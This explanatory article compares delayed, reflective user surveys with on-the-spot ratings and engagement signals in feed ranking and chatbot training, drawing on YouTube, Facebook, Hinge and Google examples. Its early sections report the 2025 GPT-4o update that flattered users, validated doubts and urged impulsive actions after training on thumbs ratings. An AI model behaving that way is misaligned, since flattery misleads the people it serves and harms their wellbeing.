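# Delayed and reflective user surveys as alternatives to in-the-moment ratings

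## Why a rating given on the spot can mislead

Companies that run feeds, online shops and chatbots mainly learn what users value by recording their behaviour and collecting ratings at the moment of use. In delayed and reflective surveys, the company instead asks people hours, days or weeks later whether an interaction was worth having, or asks them to think it over before they answer. It uses the replies to rank content, choose between versions of a product, or train a model.

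Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot which wireless headphones to buy for her old laptop. It recommends a pair and explains the choice clearly, so she presses the thumbs-up button and orders them. Over the following week the headphones keep losing their connection, and she returns them. Her rating was sincere, but when she gave it she could judge only how clear and confident the answer seemed, not whether the headphones would work. Unless somebody connects the return to the conversation or asks her again, the company's records will still show a satisfied user, and a model trained on those records will tend to give other shoppers the same sort of answer.

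### How products learn from clicks and ratings

A feed is the output of a recommender system, software that selects and orders items for each person, usually without a search query. For every post it might show, models trained on past behaviour estimate the chance that the user will click, like, comment or keep watching, actions the industry calls engagement. A value formula multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds the results, and the posts with the highest totals go to the top. Suppose a click has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10. A post with a 30% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. A post with a 10% chance of a click and a 4% chance of a comment scores 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, so it ranks higher. Real formulas often have hundreds of further terms, as Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals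 in Content Ranking*, based on a closed workshop with people from seven large platforms. Some companies, including YouTube and Facebook, add a prediction of how the user would answer a survey question. Most large platforms still rank mainly by predicted engagement.

A click looks the same whether the reader found the article useful or regretted opening it. Jonathan Stray told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that this ambiguity is basically why optimising for engagement breaks down. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the site's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the remark but rejects his view that the pattern is natural, attributing it instead to the way platforms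 rank content.

After a chatbot's model has learned to predict text, its developer usually applies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards outputs that evaluators prefer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer scores them using a set of reward signals, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. An evaluator usually judges a response immediately after reading it, much like a shopper rating a purchase on the day she orders it.

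Companies usually evaluate a new version of a feed or chatbot with an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new version and another group keeps the old one. The comparison typically covers clicks, time spent, ratings and return visits. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a test that decides a launch typically runs for one to two weeks. Companies also keep holdouts, groups of users who stay on the older version for months, to catch slower effects. But product teams are rewarded for short-term gains in usage, as Moehring and colleagues point out, so they have little reason to wait.

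In April 2025, user feedback misled OpenAI in both training and testing. The company updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and among several changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's evaluations had looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, though some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it and began to withdraw it within days. The company's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, and that the thumbs data had probably amplified it because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the version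 won its A/B tests because people came back more often.

Thumbs ratings of Anthropic's Claude show the same bias. Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto analysed about 1.5 million Claude conversations, according to Futurism's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens*, which describes their preprint. They looked for exchanges that might distort a person's beliefs or push the person into actions, and found that users rated those exchanges more favourably. Rating is optional, so the finding covers only people who chose to rate. The researchers also measured only the potential for harm and did not follow up on what happened to users, which thumbs ratings cannot show.

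### Stated, later, informed

People who want something better than a thumbs-up often ask for "reflective" feedback, a word that lumps together three separate properties. Feedback is stated if someone gave it by answering a question, rather than having their preference inferred from behaviour. It is delayed if it comes after the moment of use. It is informed if the person had seen what came of the interaction before judging it. Survey answers are always stated, but they may be delayed without being informed, informed without being delayed, or neither.

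| Signal | Stated | Later | Informed by the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper presses thumbs-up after the answer | Yes | No | No |
| Feed asks about the last session when the next one begins | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Evaluator sees a simulated outcome of the advice, then rates it at once | Yes | No | Yes, if the simulation is accurate |
| Shopper returns the headphones | No | Yes | Yes |
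| Shopper answers a survey after a week of using them | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Delaying a survey by a week doesn't help if the shopper has not yet opened the box. She knows no more than she did on the day, and she remembers the conversation less well. Returning the headphones is a late and informed response but not a stated one, so it can be misread. She may have found them cheaper elsewhere, and a shopper who finds returns a nuisance may keep a bad pair. Even a response that is late, informed and stated may not be carefully considered, because people can tick a box carelessly a month later too.

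The properties also fix different problems. The shopper's rating misled because she lacked a fact, and only information could have corrected it. Someone who scrolls through videos until two in the morning isn't missing any facts, and may have known at midnight that it was time to stop.

### Using a product more while valuing it less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models people who scroll too long. It compares a platform with a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips, takes this as a sign of pleasure, and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would move the bowl out of reach. In the model, the platform aims only to make its users happy and profit plays no role, so any failure comes from inferring preferences from behaviour.

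In the model each user has two selves. An impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen. A deliberate self considers whether the visit is worth the time, and Kleinberg and colleagues take its preferences to be what the person really wants. Four quantities describe the content and the situation:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the deliberate self while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the same time would be worth elsewhere, here set to 1.
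- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more. They call it span.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. They call it moreishness.

A session then has a wanted part and an unwanted tail. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each of them is worth *v* − *W* after subtracting the value of the lost time. Once the deliberate self has had enough, the session drags on for as long as one item after another hooks the impulsive self. That adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs the user *W* and brings nothing. Adding the two parts gives:

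expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net value would be negative, the deliberate self does not visit, and both quantities are zero. The figures below are invented for illustration and follow from the two formulas.

| Content | *v* | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
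| Starting point | 2 | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds interest for longer | 2 | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| More moreish | 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Padded out | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Too moreish | 2 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Content that holds interest for longer and content that is merely more moreish both raise the session from 10 items to 14. An A/B test on session length would count either change as the same 40% gain, although the user is better off by 4 in the first case and worse off by 4 in the second. Padded content, such as a string of instructional videos where a short one would have done, harms users even without impulse. It takes longer to deliver what they came for, and its 20 items are worth less than the original 10. If the platform keeps raising *p* from the starting point, sessions lengthen until *p* reaches about 0.91, where the user views 20 items and gets a net value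 of exactly zero. If *p* rises slightly further, the user quits. On an engagement chart, this would look like steady success until the user suddenly left.

Kleinberg and colleagues see two uses for surveys. A platform can ask people how satisfied they are and compare their answers with how long their sessions last. If changes that lengthen sessions tend to lower satisfaction, the platform should rely less on engagement. It can also ask people how much time they would like to spend. The user of the more moreish content wants 10 items and views 14, and the platform can work out from the gap of 4 that *p* is 0.8. Shrinking that gap is a poor goal in itself, because people who never visit would have no regrets about overuse either.

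All this is theory, and much of it depends on the assumption that the deliberate self's judgment is the one that counts. A person who enjoyed two idle hours and later calls them wasted may be reporting what sounds respectable. The model also doesn't cover the shopper's case. Its users know the average value of the content and receive that value as they consume it, so a good question at the end of a session would already reveal the problem. The shopper's deliberate self was in charge all along, so asking her to reflect before pressing the button would have changed little.

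### What engagement gets right

In the same model, engagement can be a good guide. Suppose that no content is more than slightly moreish (*p* at most 0.1), that the average value of an item is always within 0.05 of 2, and that the best available session is about ten items long. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a bound which implies that a platform maximising session length then gives the user at most about 1.2 less value than the best possible, which is roughly 10. They compare such content to a bowl of salad that a host can safely refill.

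Returning to a product is better evidence that a user benefits from it than staying on it for a long time. In the model, the impulsive self prolongs a visit, but the deliberate self decides whether to visit at all, so a user who keeps returning must expect some benefit. Stray made an informal version of this argument to Hendrix, saying that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. But returning doesn't show how much they benefit. In the table, the user of the more moreish content keeps coming back even though the net value has fallen from 10 to 6.

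Ranking by engagement keeps people coming back. According to Cunningham and colleagues, several platforms have kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent substantially less time on the platform and returned less. The public figures mostly measure usage. In a 2020 experiment, a similar change cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months, and users in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These comparisons somewhat overstate the effect of engagement ranking, because the ranked feeds also took the quality of posts into account. Still, effects this large are hard to explain by compulsion alone, and a company that ignored them would be discarding its largest source of evidence.

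The length of a test matters as much as the metric it uses. Facebook once removed many of the quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the feed ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active on most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and passed that of the comparison group. In both cases behaviour eventually reflected the difference in quality, but long after an ordinary launch test would have ended.

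Return visits are also an ambiguous measure for chatbots. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI treats daily, weekly and monthly returns as a sign that the product is useful, but acknowledges that people often spend less time in it because it worked. The company also promises better measures of long-term usefulness than whether someone liked an answer in the moment. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o had done well on return visits too. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that combined survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users with a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That is a correlation, and lonely people may turn to a chatbot more.

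A randomized experiment gives stronger evidence of cause. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Most of them (84.4%) used AI chiefly for productivity. The fourteen-day group reported less loneliness than the one-day group (estimated effect −0.10, *p* = 0.03), and the difference persisted two weeks after people had resumed using AI (−0.16, *p* = 0.02). They also met more people in person, partly because they asked others for help that they would otherwise have sought from the chatbot. The statistical support is moderate, and the result does not show that the assistant left users worse off overall, since people may gladly give up some company to get their work done. But these were regular users, and their return visits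 would not have revealed the added loneliness, while a survey would have done so only if they had noticed it themselves.

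## Choosing what to ask, when and whom

People can report only what a question makes them think about and what they know by the time they answer. The ChatGPT users who felt less lonely without AI assistants would probably not have mentioned loneliness if a company had asked them how good the chatbot's answers were. A company that wants to rank or train on delayed survey responses first has to decide how to word the question, how long to wait and whom to ask.

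### Four questions that sound alike

Companies can ask people whether they were satisfied with an item, found it worth their time, regret it, or want more like it. The answers often conflict. The answers below are invented examples for one viewer in an ordinary week.

| What she watched | Satisfied? | Worth her time? | Regrets it? | Wants more like it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear video on fixing a dripping tap | Yes | Yes | No | No, the tap works now |
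| An upsetting report from a war | No | Yes | No | No |
| A film that turned out dull | No | No | No, it was a fair gamble | No |
| Two hours of short clips on a work night | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A persuasive video claiming that the Earth is flat | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A satisfaction rating records enjoyment that other data may miss. In Reuters' *YouTube sharpens how it recommends videos despite fears of isolating users* (2017), YouTube software engineer Jim McFadden recalled admiring a speech by the writer David Foster Wallace, though nothing in the company's data showed how much he liked it. But ratings may not show that people who enjoyed every clip they watched had meant to spend the evening differently.

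Asking whether an item was "worth your time" has people compare it with other uses of that time. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a "yes" means that *v*, the value of the item, exceeds *W*, what the same time would be worth elsewhere. The question lets people give credit to the war report, which they could hardly call satisfying. But a yes or no doesn't record how far *v* exceeds *W*, so a video that was barely worth watching counts the same as one that changed somebody's mind about a career. A person may also think each of sixty clips was worth its minute and still call the hour a waste, so a company worried about overuse has to ask about whole sessions as well as single clips.

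Regret is about the choice, so the viewer of the dull film, who got nothing for her time, would still make the same choice again given what she knew, while the viewer of the clips blames herself for not stopping. A company that publishes a "regret rate" should therefore specify whether it counted people who would undo the choice or people who thought the result not worth it, since the film would raise only the second count. Regret is also a poor way to tell decent videos from excellent ones, because people regret neither. Asking "Do you regret watching this?" also nudges people towards finding something to regret, which a question offering both answers avoids.

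"Do you want more like this?" is the easiest question to turn into a ranking, because it concerns what the feed should do next. It undervalues anything people need only once, such as the tap video, and people may answer yes on the same impulse that made them watch. "Like this" is also vague, since a viewer may take it to mean the subject, the presenter or the length.

None of the four would expose the flat-earth video, because its viewer doesn't know it is false. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, then the company's vice president of engineering, gives the same example of a video that may satisfy viewers but YouTube does not want to recommend. YouTube has trained evaluators judge the accuracy of such material, and it demotes videos classed as "borderline" by the evaluators and by models trained on their decisions. Goodrow adds that surveys show this content satisfies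 only a very small portion of viewers. Surveys therefore help on average, but satisfied believers still rate the content well, so YouTube needs a separate check on accuracy whatever it asks viewers.

### YouTube's four-star rule

YouTube turned to surveys after finding problems with two simpler measures, clicks and watch time. Clicks rewarded misleading titles, so in 2012 the company added watch time to its recommendations, and views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time was also unreliable. Goodrow mentions nights when he stayed up watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

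His answer is "valued watchtime". YouTube asks viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time they spent on it only if they give four or five:

valued watch time = total minutes spent on videos rated four or five stars

Suppose a user gives five stars to a 10-minute video, four to a 20-minute one and three to a 30-minute one. Only 30 of her 60 minutes count, because the rule excludes videos rated below four stars. If she had given the longest video one more star, all 60 would have counted. The rule treats three stars the same as one, and a small change in how people use the scale can change the total a lot. A generous rater and a severe one may feel the same about a video, yet it may count for only one of them.

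The rule also still rewards length. If a creator stretches a 10-minute lesson to 20 minutes and its rating falls from five stars to four, its valued watch time doubles. A four-star threshold discourages padding only when the padding annoys viewers enough to lower the rating to three stars. Asking whether the video was "worth your time" would at least prompt viewers to consider its length.

YouTube asks people who give a video one or two stars why they rated it so low, and asks people who give four or five whether, for instance, it was inspirational or meaningful. The answers help distinguish low ratings that call for different responses. A misleading title calls for a change in ranking for everybody, whereas one viewer's dislike of tennis calls only for less tennis in that person's feed. In Goodrow's description, people who give three stars get no follow-up, although three is just below a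 high rating.

YouTube still uses satisfaction surveys. In 2026 its help page on recommendations lists them among the primary signals, along with watch history, searches, subscriptions and likes, and says they help YouTube understand satisfaction and not just watch time. The page doesn't disclose how much weight the answers carry.

### Facebook's path to "worth your time"

Facebook began by showing people two posts that could be in their feed and asking which they would most want to see (Tas and Chiraphadhanakul, 2015, *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories*). If people chose the post that the ranking had placed lower, the company took this as a sign of error. A choice between two posts avoids the problem that some raters are more generous than others, and it matches the decision a feed has to make. The survey also showed that engagement can be a poor measure of what people want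 to see. Viral hoaxes drew many comments and shares, but people often preferred the posts they were compared with. Facebook began ranking viral posts lower when a significant number of people voted against them in these comparisons.

A pairwise choice doesn't show whether either post was any good, so Facebook's daily survey also asked people to give a star rating in answer to "how much did you want to see this story in your News Feed?" (Zhang and Chen, 2016, *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories*). Both questions are about wanting to see a post, which people can judge from a headline, and not about what they got from reading it. Facebook also tried a narrower question, asking members of its rating programme to score stories from "really not informative" to "really informative", according to TechRadar's *Here's how Facebook will make your News Feed more 'informative'*.

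In 2019 Facebook began asking users "Is this post worth your time?", first about links and by August about photos and videos. *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) explains that in the same period Facebook also began asking about relationships. It asked people to list their closest friends, how interested they were in a particular Page and how important a particular group was to them. An answer about a friend is relevant to everything that friend posts, and users can give it without remembering a particular post. Meta, Facebook's parent company, still uses this approach. According to Meta's *Friend Bubbles* (2026), it asks randomly selected users whether they feel close to a named connection in real life, and a model trained on the yes-or-no answers estimates closeness every week for trillions of pairs of people.

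Closeness is a limited guide to what people want to see, since a close friend may post often about a sport that bores them. Gupta (2021), in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, acknowledges this and announces tests that would ask people whether they wanted more or fewer posts about a subject, such as cooking, sports or politics. Facebook also planned to ask which posts people found inspirational and what kinds they wanted to see less of, and to look closely at posts with many angry reactions. Naming the subject is clearer than asking about posts "like this". Asking about inspiration is riskier because it assumes that good posts are inspiring, so a useful notice about a road closure would score badly.

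In March 2026, Meta's page on how Feed orders posts from friends, Pages and groups still described the "worth your time" surveys. The page sorts Meta's predictions into three groups by how well they indicate value. The prediction that a user will find a post worth their time is in the middle group, with the predictions of likes and comments. The top group, which Meta tends to use most, includes predictions of clicks, shares, viewing time and how likely the user is to want more or less from whoever shared the post.

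Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a shorter public summary that the company updated in June 2026, lists ten predictions and leaves out "worth your time". This is weak evidence that Meta has dropped it, because the company said when it introduced these summaries that each covers only the ten most important models. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, also updated in June, lists no survey-based prediction either, although the company had announced in January that a survey model helped rank Reels, its short videos. Most likely, "worth your time" still affects Feed but matters less than at least ten other predictions.

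### How long to wait

The longer the delay before a survey, the more likely people are to have seen the consequences of an interaction, but the less likely they are to remember it. Suppose an answer is useful only if the person has seen how things turned out and still remembers the interaction. If the two are independent, the share of useful answers is the share of people who have seen the outcome multiplied by the share who remember the interaction. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

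| When the company asks | Shopper's outcome known | Shopper remembers the advice | Useful answers, shopper | Useful answers, comedy clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| After a day | 5% | 95% | 5% | 60% |
| After a week | 80% | 75% | 60% | 15% |
| After a month | 98% | 30% | 29% | 2% |

A comedy clip has had its full effect by the time it ends, so its last column reflects only an assumed loss of memory. The shopper's headphones need time to arrive and to fail, so a week suits them best. No single delay works for a product that offers both jokes and advice. A company can improve its chance of a useful answer by showing people the item again when it asks, which reminds them of the facts but may also revive their first impression. Memory also has biases, so a late answer differs from an early one by more than forgotten detail.

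Surveys about late-night scrolling call for a shorter delay. The viewer needs some distance from the impulse, and a night's sleep may provide it. McFadden told Reuters he worried that too many people felt the hours they spent each night on sports highlights, comedy clips and make-up tutorials were a waste. People can judge that better the next morning than right after the last clip, and they will have forgotten little by then.

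Company descriptions can make surveys sound later than they are. The actual timing, so far as the companies and reporters have published it, looks like this:

| Question | When people answer it |
|---|---|
| Facebook's choice between two stories | With both stories in view, perhaps before reading either |
| Facebook's paid panel | During the same daily session in which they read the stories |
| Meta's interest survey for Reels | In the feed, about a video just viewed |
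| YouTube's star rating | After watching, with no published interval |
| Facebook's "Is this post worth your time?" | No published interval; "this post" suggests one that is on the screen |
| YouTube's question about the past week | Up to seven days after watching |
| Hinge's question about a date | About four days after two people swap phone numbers |

Gupta claims that Facebook's survey approach "largely occurs outside the immediate reaction to a post". This is plausible if it means that answering a survey question differs from pressing "like", since users must think a little about whether the post was worth their time. But a survey can prompt thought without being delayed, and Facebook has published nothing to show that it waits days, or even hours, before asking.

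YouTube's survey about the past week has better credentials, but the account of it often circulates in undated copies that make it look recent, including one on the Arab News site with a 2026 copyright line. The text is a Reuters report of 29 November 2017, and the "January" when it says the new ranking began is January 2017. One version of the survey offered five grades for a video from the past seven days, ranging from "one of the best" through "about average" to "one of the worst".

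The one-week window is a maximum, so some viewers may have answered an hour after watching. Someone choosing "one of the best" has to compare the video with the rest of the week's viewing, which a star rating doesn't require. A person who watched nothing good all week could therefore still truthfully call something one of the best. YouTube executives acknowledged that if a viewer gave the top answer to a video calling the moon landing a hoax, the service would recommend it more widely.

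### Waiting for an event

The dating app Hinge surveys users after they swap phone numbers with a match, because it cannot observe a first date outside the app. It found that these users met on average four days after swapping numbers, according to Elite Daily's *Hinge's Newest Feature*, and set the delay to match. The feature, called We Met, launched on iPhones on 16 October 2018. It asks whether the two people met and, if so, whether the other was "the type of person you'd like to see again". Users can answer only yes or no, as Refinery29 (2018) reported, and their dates never see the answers.

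Hinge has to recommend other people, so it asks users about the type of person they met instead of asking them to rate the date. In early tests, 90% of users reported a great first date but only 72% wanted a second. If both figures cover the same people, at least 18% enjoyed the first date but didn't want a second, and Hinge's final question would distinguish them from the rest. The word "type" is somewhat ambiguous, since a user may like the type but dislike the individual.

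Because four days is an average, many couples have not met by day four. Hinge's *What is We Met* explains that users who have not yet been on the date can return to the question later through their list of matches. This leaves the timing to the user, and people who forget won't answer. Asking again automatically a week later would get answers from more of them.

The question also appears only when someone opens the app. A person whose date went very well has less reason to open it and may delete it, so a highly successful match can go unreported. Hinge planned to read the replies alongside app deletions and longer email surveys, according to Global Dating Insights' *'We Met' Gives Hinge Feedback on Users' First Dates*. People also delete the app because they are unhappy with it, so a deletion alone doesn't show that a match succeeded, but an email survey can reach both groups and ask why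 they left.

Hinge's approach depends on an event that the company can date, at least roughly, from a sign in its own product. Most items in a feed lead to no such event. Chatbots fall in between, because some conversations end in a purchase, a job application or a repair, and a survey prompt can follow that action.

### Whom to ask

A company can invite users at random, pay a panel or listen to volunteers. Only random invitations are designed to show how common an opinion is among all users. Facebook was surveying tens of thousands of people a day by 2015, and Reuters reported that YouTube was surveying nearly 10% of its users in 2017, which would be close to 150 million of its 1.5 billion users. Even with random invitations, people who reply may differ from those who don't, and companies try to correct for that afterwards.

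The company also has to choose whether to sample views or people. On a service where a tenth of the users watch 100 videos a day and everyone else watches two, picking views at random sends about 85% of the questions to the heavy users, while picking people at random sends them only 10%. Sampling views measures how good the average view is, not how the average person fares. A company that wants to protect light users, or to learn whether heavy use is making people unhappy, has to sample people.

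Either way, a survey inside the app can't reach people once they quit, which is when their answers would be most informative. Researchers can fill part of this gap by sampling from everyone who used the service in, say, the past three months and emailing those who have since left.

Facebook's paid panel was small but gave detailed feedback. It started in August 2014 with 30 people in Knoxville, Tennessee, and had grown to 600 across the United States by January 2015. Beck reports in *Facebook Is Using Humans To Improve News Feed Quality*, drawing on an account by the journalist Steven Levy, that members spent four hours a day scrolling through their own feeds on a computer, answered eight questions about each story and wrote a paragraph on how they felt about it. Digital Trends reports that they covered about 100 stories a day, or a little under two and a half minutes per story.

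MarTech's *Facebook's Human News Feed Raters Are Now Working Worldwide* reports that Facebook expanded the panel abroad in the late summer of 2015. By February 2016, Facebook was surveying more than a thousand people a day.

Detailed answers helped because they revealed things the company had not known to ask about. Panel members said they often pressed "like" on a friend's post to show their tie to the friend, with little interest in the story itself, but did not do this with news (TNW, 2015). Adam Mosseri, who oversaw News Feed at the time, described the opposite problem in a Slate article that Carrigan (2016) quotes in *The rise of human centred data science at Facebook*. He said people love some posts without ever interacting with them. A click model undervalues such posts, and a survey with a fixed list of answers might not have uncovered the reason.

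The panel's drawbacks come from the same features. Six hundred people rating 100 stories each produce 60,000 ratings a day, but these are still the opinions of only 600 people. Even if they were a perfectly random sample, an estimate of the share of people holding some view would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, compared with one point for a survey of 10,000. People also don't normally spend over two minutes on each post and write a paragraph about it. Panel members were paid to reflect, though with hardly any delay, and may have come to value posts that gave them something to write about. According to SFist's *We All Work for Facebook* (2016), members were a demographically representative sample of people around the country, but matching a population on age or sex doesn't ensure a match on taste.

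Facebook sensibly ran the panel and the large survey side by side. Paid raters can show which questions matter and how people understand them, and surveying a random sample can then show how common the answers are.

Volunteers cost almost nothing and supply far more data. They choose when to give a thumbs up or down, hide a post or file a complaint, so their feedback over-represents people with strong feelings or a habit of rating. The favourable thumbs that Claude users gave to potentially harmful conversations came from such volunteers. This feedback is useful for detecting problems. If a dozen people report that an appliance video told them to do something dangerous, the company doesn't need a random sample before checking the video. But the proportion of complaints among volunteers is not a reliable estimate of the proportion of users who are unhappy.

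### A draft survey

Imagine a video service that offers entertainment and practical advice, and that wants to know which videos people are glad to have watched. Two days after someone watches a video, the service shows its title and picture, with the day on which the person watched it, and asks:

1. Do you remember watching this video? *(Yes / No)*
2. Was it worth the time you spent on it? *(Definitely / Mostly / Not really / Not at all / Too early to say)*
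3. What is the main reason for your answer?
   - *If it was worth it:* I enjoyed it / I learned something / I used it to do something / Another reason
   - *If it was not:* It was longer than it needed to be / It was not what the title promised / I tried the advice and it did not work / I had meant to do something else / Another reason
4. Should we show you more videos on this subject, about as many as now, or fewer?

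The service first asks whether people remember the video, because someone who has forgotten it might judge its title instead. A "no" ends the survey, but the service keeps the answer, since people probably forget mediocre videos more often than good ones. Discarding these answers would make the remaining videos look better than they were.

"Worth the time" is the main question because the service offers such different things, and people can apply it to both a comedy and a plumbing lesson. Satisfaction fits the comedy better, and regret would reveal little about either unless something had gone wrong. A four-point scale records some of the differences in degree that a yes or no would lose, and it has no neutral option for people who want to avoid giving an opinion. "Too early to say" means someone who hasn't tried the repair yet doesn't have to guess, and the service can ask that person again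 a week later.

The reasons come after the verdict so that they don't influence it. Each negative reason points to a different remedy. Excess length and misleading titles are faults of the video, failed advice is a reason to check accuracy, and "I had meant to do something else" identifies regret without using the word. The service would shuffle the reasons so that the first one listed has no advantage.

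The last question names the subject so that respondents don't have to guess what "like this" means. It is separate from the rating because the tap video deserves top marks, but the viewer doesn't need another one. The service can then recommend the video to other people with dripping taps without showing this viewer more like it.

Two days is a compromise. It lets a late-night mood pass and gives some people time to try what they learned, while most should still recognise the video. The service can test this choice by asking a second random group the same four questions as soon as the video ends. The second question omits "looking back" because the phrase would make no sense to that group. With 2,000 answers from each group, the difference between them would be accurate to within about three percentage points, provided the people who answered resembled those who didn't. The service should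 count everyone who answered, including those who had forgotten the video, because leaving them out would make the delayed group's results look better only by removing the forgettable videos.

The service picks people at random from everyone who used it in the previous three months, then picks one of each person's recent views at random, so light users count as much as heavy users. It also sends the questions by email, because some people will not open the app two days later. People tired of surveys answer carelessly, so it surveys nobody more than once in three months. Before launch, it pays thirty people to answer the draft and explain each choice aloud. If several of them take "worth the time" to mean "educational", the service rewrites the question before collecting 4,000 answers.

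## Turning a few answers into a score for every item

The imaginary video service collected 4,000 survey answers, each from one person about one video. Its feed has to rank thousands of videos for millions of people, so it has no answer for nearly all pairs of person and video. Asking more often would help only a little, because people open a feed to watch videos and they ignore most survey questions. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, report that users of a large Google recommender system answered about 2% of the satisfaction surveys they saw.

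Companies fill the gap with a survey-prediction model, which learns from the few answers received how any user would probably answer about any item. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is no different in principle from predicting a click, and five of the seven platforms at their workshop were already using item-level surveys. A careful company goes through these steps:

1. Show the survey after randomly chosen viewings.
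2. Record every showing, including the ones people ignored.
3. Give more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom answer.
4. Train the model on the weighted answers.
5. Test it on answers held back from training.
6. Add its predictions to the value formula.

### Recording the people who ignore the question

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta survey that appeared at random positions in a video feed, whether the person had watched, liked or skipped the video. If Meta had surveyed only people who finished a video, it would have received few responses from those who disliked it enough to swipe away.

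Random selection covers only the videos that the ranking showed, which are not a random sample of all videos. If someone's feed has never included woodworking, she won't be surveyed about it, and the model has to predict her opinion from other people's answers or from her other interests.

A company also needs to keep records of ignored surveys to tell which kinds of people don't answer. At a 2% response rate, a million surveys produce 20,000 answers and 980,000 blanks. For each blank, the company still knows who ignored the survey, which video it was about and the time of day.

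### Weighting the answers

Suppose a service shows its survey to 1,000 viewers of a video, of whom 200 are fans of the creator and 800 are casual viewers.

| Viewers | Saw the survey | Response rate | Answers | Mean rating | Weight per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 200 | 10% | 20 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Casual viewers | 800 | 2% | 16 | 3.0 | 50 |

The plain average of the 36 answers is (20 × 4.5 + 16 × 3.0) / 36 = 3.83. If everyone had answered, the average would have been 0.2 × 4.5 + 0.8 × 3.0 = 3.3. The difference is nonresponse bias, which arises because fans are a fifth of the audience but more than half of the respondents.

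To correct it, the service divides 1 by each group's response rate and uses the result as a weight. A fan's answer then stands for 10 fans, and a casual viewer's answer for 50 casual viewers:

weighted mean = (20 × 10 × 4.5 + 16 × 50 × 3.0) / (20 × 10 + 16 × 50) = 3,300 / 1,000 = 3.3

Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the chance that a person answers. In training, the weight multiplies the penalty for a wrong prediction, so a mistake about a casual viewer counts five times as much as the same mistake about a fan.

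Google's data follow the same pattern as the invented example. Christakopoulou and colleagues found that response rates rose with satisfaction scores, so their dataset consisted mostly of satisfied answers. A feed ranked on such data would work better for people who like filling in surveys than for people who don't.

A company doesn't know which real users are fans and which are casual viewers, so it has to estimate each person's chance of answering. Google used one neural network whose lower part turns information about the user, the video and the situation into a shared set of numbers. One branch uses these numbers to predict whether the user will answer, and another uses them to predict the rating. The first branch learns from every survey shown, while the second learns only from the answers, weighting each answer by the inverse of the response rate that the first branch predicts.

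Because 98% of the surveys shown went unanswered, the response branch had few answers to learn from. Google's team discarded most of the unanswered surveys so that answered and unanswered ones were equally common, which made the model learn faster and more accurately. This also inflated the predicted response rates, so the team scaled them back afterwards. On average, the correction turns a predicted 50% into 2%.

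TikTok built a separate model for the same purpose. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of the model's most important inputs is how many surveys the user has submitted before. Meta's correction in *Retentive Relevance* used age, region, time on the platform and activity level.

### When weighting fails

Weighting works if, among people the service treats as alike, those who answer have the same opinions as those who don't. Suppose instead that half of the casual viewers would rate the video 4 and the other half would rate it 2, and that 3% of the first half answer but only 1% of the second. The response rate for casual viewers is still 2% and their true average is still 3.0, but the service now receives twelve 4s and four 2s from them, an average of 3.5. The weighted mean for all viewers is then 3.7, which is closer to the true mean of 3.3 than the unweighted 4.06 is, but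 the service could not detect the remaining error from its records.

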